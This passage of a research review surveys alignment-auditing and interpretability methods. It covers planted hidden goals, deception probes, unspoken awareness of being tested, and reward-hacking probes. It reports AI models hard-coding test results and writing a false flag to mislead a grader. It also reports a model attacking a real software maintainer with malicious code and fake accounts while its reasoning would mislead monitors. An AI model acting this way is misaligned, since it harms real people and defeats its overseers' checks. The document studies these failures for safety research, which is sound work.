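Each of the three best tools uses a second language model to write a varied set of prompts, run them all and return the results, without looking inside the audited model. The same techniques were no better than chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

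One reason to send many prompts is that some behaviours need a trigger. The model that favours Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that use activations helped the agent catch it. When made to write users' messages in bulk, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The tools that use activations had been run on 50 generic prompts. If none of those came from an Anthropic researcher, none of them triggered the behaviour.

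All 56 models had something to find, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test that also checked for false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. But the sabotage models had not learned to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier task.

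### Reading activations and steering them

Three of the tools in *AuditBench* read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network directly into likely next words. Two others steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. One direction came from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. The other came from the difference between answers with an opening likely to draw out a confession and answers with an ordinary one.

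The activation oracle and the confession direction were the best of the five methods, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens made little difference, and honesty steering made results much worse. So neither reading methods nor steering methods were clearly better overall.

Honesty steering failed because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agent noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and pursued false leads. Adding the direction did change what the model wrote, but a confession produced this way isn't evidence that the model misbehaves. An auditor could measure this problem by steering a model with no planted behaviour and counting its confessions.

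How researchers planted and hid the behaviour mattered more than the type of tool. The next table shows the average effect of adding one of the five activation tools and the results for the best tool overall.

| Planted with | Hidden by | Average effect of activation tools | Continuing raw text, many prompts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Conversations | Imitation | less than 1 point | modest gain |
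| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points | gain of 2.1 points at most |

The first row understates how well the better activation tools worked, because its average includes honesty steering, which lowered the agent's score by 11 points. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat.

The last column shows how much the winning tool's success depended on models being trained with documents. The tool's overall average of 58.0% implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained with conversations. Continuing raw text is a natural way to make a model repeat its training documents, so the tool partly recovers the training data, much as sparse autoencoders did in the earlier audits. On the models that learned the behaviour from conversations and were trained with KTO to hide it, 9 of 12 tools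 did worse than plain chat. Nobody knows which of the four rows best represents goals that arise by accident.

### From evidence to a correct guess

While developing their tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a quicker test, in which a judge decided whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

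First, agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could use raw text continuation one prompt at a time, it never tried it. When agents could write the start of the model's answers, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Second, a tool can draw the agent away from a method that was working. The agent identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in only 37 with Petri's summaries. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64.

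Third, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for an attempt to please the user.

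These failures illustrate usable information, which depends on the reader as well as the text. The judge could recognise a clue because it already knew the hidden behaviour, but the agent had to come up with the behaviour itself. A stronger agent might close part of the gap. Researchers can compare tools fairly by using the same reader for each, as *Pando* (2026) does with models that have planted decision rules. GPT-5.1 reads ten of a model's answers and the output of one tool, then writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to new inputs. The most useful addition was the model's own explanation, obtained by writing the start of its answer for it, but only if the model had learned to explain itself faithfully. Performance declined when the explanations were unfaithful.

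### Why the tools help in audits

Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools of the same kinds did not help predict ordinary behaviour. One possible explanation is that planted goals are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and others, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Training on a single theme changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An ordinary mistake, such as misreading a function because of its parameter names, comes from everything the model has learned and may leave no such trace.

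Another explanation is that searching for a hypothesis differs from testing one. Suppose an auditor begins with 1,000 possible hidden behaviours, and a tool's output mentions 20 topics, one of which is right. This narrows the search to 20 candidates, a gain of log₂(1,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 5.6 bits, and the auditor can check each by talking to the model. The output helps even if it contains no information about causes. In the prediction task, readers already had a single candidate cause, and the tools' outputs nearly always mentioned it whether or not it had any effect, so a mention gave almost no evidence of an effect.

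The models with planted goals had learned to keep clues out of their answers, so the reader could learn less without the tool than in the prediction task, and a tool had more to add.

The results from *AuditBench* favour the first explanation, at least for tools that use activations. The agent had to search for a hypothesis in all 56 models, but these tools helped on average only where the model had been trained on documents about its behaviour and had learned to hide it by imitation. If the need to search were enough, the tools should also have helped with the other three groups. But readable traces can't be the whole explanation, because a trace is useful only to someone who doesn't yet know the subject of the training. Researchers could learn more by crossing the two factors. They could ask about the effects of specific prompt edits on models with planted goals, and have agents search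 ordinary models for behaviour they haven't been told about.

### Labels for deception

Many researchers hope to replace such searches with a probe that detects deception while the model is in use. To know whether the probe works, they need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which the model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking and identify three sources of wrong labels.

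A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably acting on reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a model summarises loan applications for a second model, which decides on them. Training rewards the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor doesn't penalise. It might be planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think reflex is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

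The second is role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the US president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, told him that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts it had received. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it very often named AI researchers. Gemini may have been speaking false lines as an actor does, so it isn't clear that it was lying to anyone.

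The third is a change of belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise, whereas with the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. The Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, but someone who assumed it hadn't would label Gemini's answers as lies.

Wrong labels can give a high score to a probe that can't detect strategic deception. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers labelled deceptive are role-play and the other 10 are strategic deception. A probe that detects all of the role-play and none of the strategic deception finds 90% of the labelled cases. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a probe with such a score could detect strategic deception, but they argue that nobody could tell from the score.

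Researchers can instead label a model's behavior as deceptive when its written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These labels are fairly reliable for current models, but they are wrong whenever a model deceives without writing down its intention. A probe trained on them might also learn to detect mentions of deception, which a monitor could find by reading the text.

Researchers who plant a goal know what they trained the model to do, but not necessarily what it believes, because training shapes actions directly and beliefs only indirectly. Checking whether the model holds a planted belief takes the same work as for any other model, and training it to hide the belief makes this harder because asking no longer helps. For example, one of the reward-bias model's 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect the model, so hiding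 the goal also serves the goal. The model's denials could therefore be strategic. But the researchers also trained it directly to conceal the goal, so the denials could equally be a habit.

Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect a model's behaviour beyond what it says about them. For example, a model can learn to believe that the user is a woman and not to reveal this, while the belief still influences its advice. Agents that use tools also take actions, which an auditor can compare with their words. If a coding agent alters a test and then reports that its program passes, the report is misleading, but altering the test could be a reflex. To check, the auditor can tell the agent that a supervisor will compare the test with the original, and see whether the agent changes its approach.

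## Investigations of frontier models before and after release

When researchers train a goal into a model for an audit, they can compare the auditors' answer with that goal. They can't do this when a frontier model behaves strangely for reasons nobody planned. The first clue is often informational, such as a text description of an activation or a probe's reading, or it comes from the model's written reasoning. Investigators then have to decide what further evidence would confirm the clue.

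### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic investigated this with natural-language autoencoders before releasing the model. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the autoencoders' descriptions well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". They also counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. Mentions of the language the model eventually used were common, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

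The investigators suspected that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of the other language. The evidence at this point was informational, since a reader could infer the language of the reply from the descriptions. But the counts alone can't distinguish a belief about the user from a plan to answer in Russian, because either could lead to the word "Russian" appearing in a description.

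The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. So the word wasn't necessary for the switch, which fits the early references but doesn't test the claim about the user. Their next step, a search of the training data, was more informative. They guessed that the data contained conversations in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for slight signs of a user's "real" language. They found such conversations.

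This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Retraining the model without the faulty conversations would show whether they caused the behaviour, but a developer has reason to correct them either way.

Researchers sometimes have a hypothesis before they use the autoencoder. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its own calculations kept giving 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and used the autoencoder's descriptions to investigate.

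### A rigged tool

In a different test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. It might have been trying to deceive the user about the tool, or relying on an answer it had already worked out.

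The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it saw the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive.

To check this account, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. Its answer drew on the tool's output of 492, but more strongly on this early result.

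The graphs provide evidence closer to an interventional effect, but they estimate effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to slight changes. A stronger test would replace the early result with its value from a problem whose answer is 481 and check whether the model then reports 481.

Even that would only show where the 491 came from. The conclusion about deception rests on finding no earlier references to it, which is weak evidence because the descriptions can be incomplete. In another test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the descriptions of neighbouring words didn't mention any suspicion.

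### A false flag in a script

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros, which are short names that a program expands into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. The descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and about using the variable to mislead it, none of which appeared in the model's written output.

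The script shows that the flag was false. Its purpose is less certain, because the only evidence for it comes from the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this case with the experiment on another model, Opus 4.6, using an artificial task. When they edited "reward" to "penalty", the model gave more odd numbers. This result makes it more credible that descriptions can pick up reasoning about rewards, but it doesn't show that this particular description was right.

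A closer test would change what the model believes about the grader, as with the model that adds chocolate to recipes. If the model uses the flag to mislead a grader that reads it, the model should drop the flag once it believes that the grader checks only the code. If it has only learned to write reassuring variable names, the flag should stay.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests, since it may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

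To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grading model read the descriptions at 50 random positions in each response. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description referred to a test. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grading model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

They couldn't observe what the model really believed, so they made three changes that should have affected it:

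- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of these the model never mentioned a test. Among coding sessions from inside Anthropic, it flagged 2 of 50, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model with the difference between its activations when a prompt said it was being tested and when a similar prompt didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
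- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

False alarms alone could exceed the 5% threshold. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 of them would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9% of transcripts. The coding sessions suggest a similar rate, with 2 false alarms in 50, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 14%. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is being tested.

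A harder problem is that all three changes could affect the descriptions without affecting any belief. A description counts as showing awareness if it mentions a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). The model might recognise that style without suspecting that it is being tested, and a realistic rewrite removes the style. Steering adds information about testing to the activations that the verbaliser reads. Together, the three results are good evidence that the descriptions reflect test-related information that the model doesn't mention, but they don't show that this information changes its behaviour. To find out, researchers could steer the model away from the idea of testing and count how often it blackmails Kyle.

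A simpler method is to ask the model whether it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question may prompt the model to connect clues it hadn't connected during the task, and that the model might not answer honestly. An incident two months after their paper showed how far a model's answers can diverge from its actions.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes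 the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas". This suggested an explanation, which was that it thought they were characters in the exercise. In August, UK AISI was still unsure to what extent the agent had believed this. The explanation can be tested because it implies that the model would attack less often if it learned that the maintainer was real:

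P( attack | do(tell the model the target is real) ) < P( attack )

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, changed misleading words such as "personas" to "people", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer.

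The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four clarifications, the model usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. The true rate could be as low as about 89%, so a sample of this size could miss a small effect. But if the attack had depended on a mistaken belief that the clarifications would correct, the rate should have fallen well below that.

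This doesn't quite settle what the model believed during the attack. When the researchers repeated their questions after every turn in the runs with 16 clarifications, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although what it had seen in the meantime didn't justify this. A judge model found that the results of the attacking model's actions were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Either the belief made no difference to the attack, or the model kept returning to the belief because it was pursuing the attack.

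Järviniemi and colleagues call the latter pattern motivated reasoning. They identified 15 invalid justifications that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real, and all of them pointed towards a simulation. The commonest, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Many real developers use such files. In bits, the support that the file gives to the idea of a simulation is

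log₂( P(file | simulated maintainer) ÷ P(file | real maintainer) )

which is 0 if the file is equally likely in both cases. The designer of an exercise might be a little more likely to include one, but this would hardly justify the model's confidence. In 21% of answers, the model cited the match between the project's subject and the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for words from that theme.

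In another version, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", repeating that the maintainers were real and telling the model to leave them alone. The attack continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is still worrying, but the drop from 25 shows that the order had a large effect, whereas stating the facts had none. The summary also listed the attack among the model's next steps, so the model may have been partly following an inherited plan. Replays that kept the facts but removed the plan could test this.

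The written reasoning would have misled a monitor as well as an investigator. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic had examined that incident and others in September and concluded that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

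### Why other models stopped

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a similar temptation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
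| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but if their written reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack when attacking becomes easier. Researchers could check this by removing the barriers to attacking.

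The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs, whereas the newer models did so much more often. They may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising a test. The same uncertainty applies to Opus 5.5, which never attacked in the replays of the original incident. Steering the models away from test awareness would help to separate these explanations if researchers counted attacks as well as references to testing. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have attacked less often if it had taken the targets to be real.

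### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by stealing the answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs of three leading open models, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

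Its researchers wrote simple examples of code with and without reward hacking and took the difference between the average activations:

direction = average activation with hacking − average activation without it

A probe then measures how far a new activation points in this direction. To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the web texts that activated it most. One described manufacturers who make computers run fast only during speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to cheat.

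Goodfire reports that the probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. This would make them valuable monitors, especially since having a second language model read every run is slow and expensive. But even high accuracy would only show that reward hacking is decodable. Accuracy also has to be compared with the base rate, since a detector that always reports hacking is right 96% of the time on a benchmark where a model hacks in 96% of runs.

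Detection isn't enough to support the claim that models "know" when they are hacking. The direction responds to descriptions of cheating in web texts, so it might also respond when a model considers cheating and decides against it. Researchers could test this on runs in which the model discusses a shortcut but doesn't take it. Goodfire also counts recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests as a sign of reward hacking, so a probe might detect those thoughts rather than the cheating itself.

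Detection also does not show that the direction contributes to the hacking. As with the truth probe in Gemma, researchers would have to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

Whether this matters depends on how developers use the probe. A reliable correlation between the probe's reading and hacking is enough for pausing a suspicious run or finding a broken test environment, but suppressing the direction prevents hacking only if the direction helps cause it. If developers instead trained a model to keep the probe's reading low, the model might learn to hack without activating the direction, and the probe would stop working as a monitor.

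### Usefulness or causal identification

Some interpretability researchers argue for this kind of practical standard. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise judged their autoencoders partly by whether the tools helped agents audit the reward-bias model. They accept that the descriptions give no insight into the algorithms a model implements, but plan to use them in future pre-release audits to check for unspoken awareness of being tested.

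One argument for this approach is that the older measures were poor. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a good reconstruction score or a sparse set of features is little evidence about what a network has learned. If a team judges a tool by whether it finds the cause of a strange reply, somebody can at least check the result. By this standard, the investigation of the Russian replies succeeded, even though nobody traced the circuit behind them.

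Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a set of tests may be unable to distinguish two explanations of a network, however often researchers repeat the tests.

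Suppose a model cheats in 90 of 100 benchmark runs and mentions hidden tests in exactly those 90. A probe for cheating and a probe for talk of tests would both detect the cheating with 100% accuracy. In ordinary office work, the model might cheat in 5 of 100 runs without mentioning tests, and mention tests without cheating in 20 others. The probe for talk of tests would miss all 5 cases of cheating and raise 20 false alarms. A few runs in which the model discussed tests without cheating would reveal the difference between the probes, but more runs of the original benchmark never would.

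Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which probes based on sparse autoencoders failed on data that differed from their training data. They also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. They conclude that researchers should say which alternatives their evidence excludes and under what conditions they expect a result to carry over, not that researchers should abandon these tools.

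Joshi and colleagues are right about what a proxy can establish, but that doesn't make causal experiments sufficient. An intervention that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, as they note about refusal. Testing tools on varied data will also expose many of the same failures, and a pragmatic team can do this without first settling which causal account is correct. The two sides are closest where Joshi and colleagues allow the standard to depend on the task. Steering a network requires more precise knowledge of it than sorting its outputs into two classes, and editing a single fact requires the most.

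The disagreement matters most when researchers can't test a tool on the cases they care about. A company that uses a probe to monitor for reward hacking can have people read a sample of runs, including ones the probe didn't flag, and measure how many hacks it missed. Researchers can't collect a similar sample of cases where a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, since the behaviour looks the same either way. They have to argue from proxies instead, and the argument depends on which other explanations they have ruled out.
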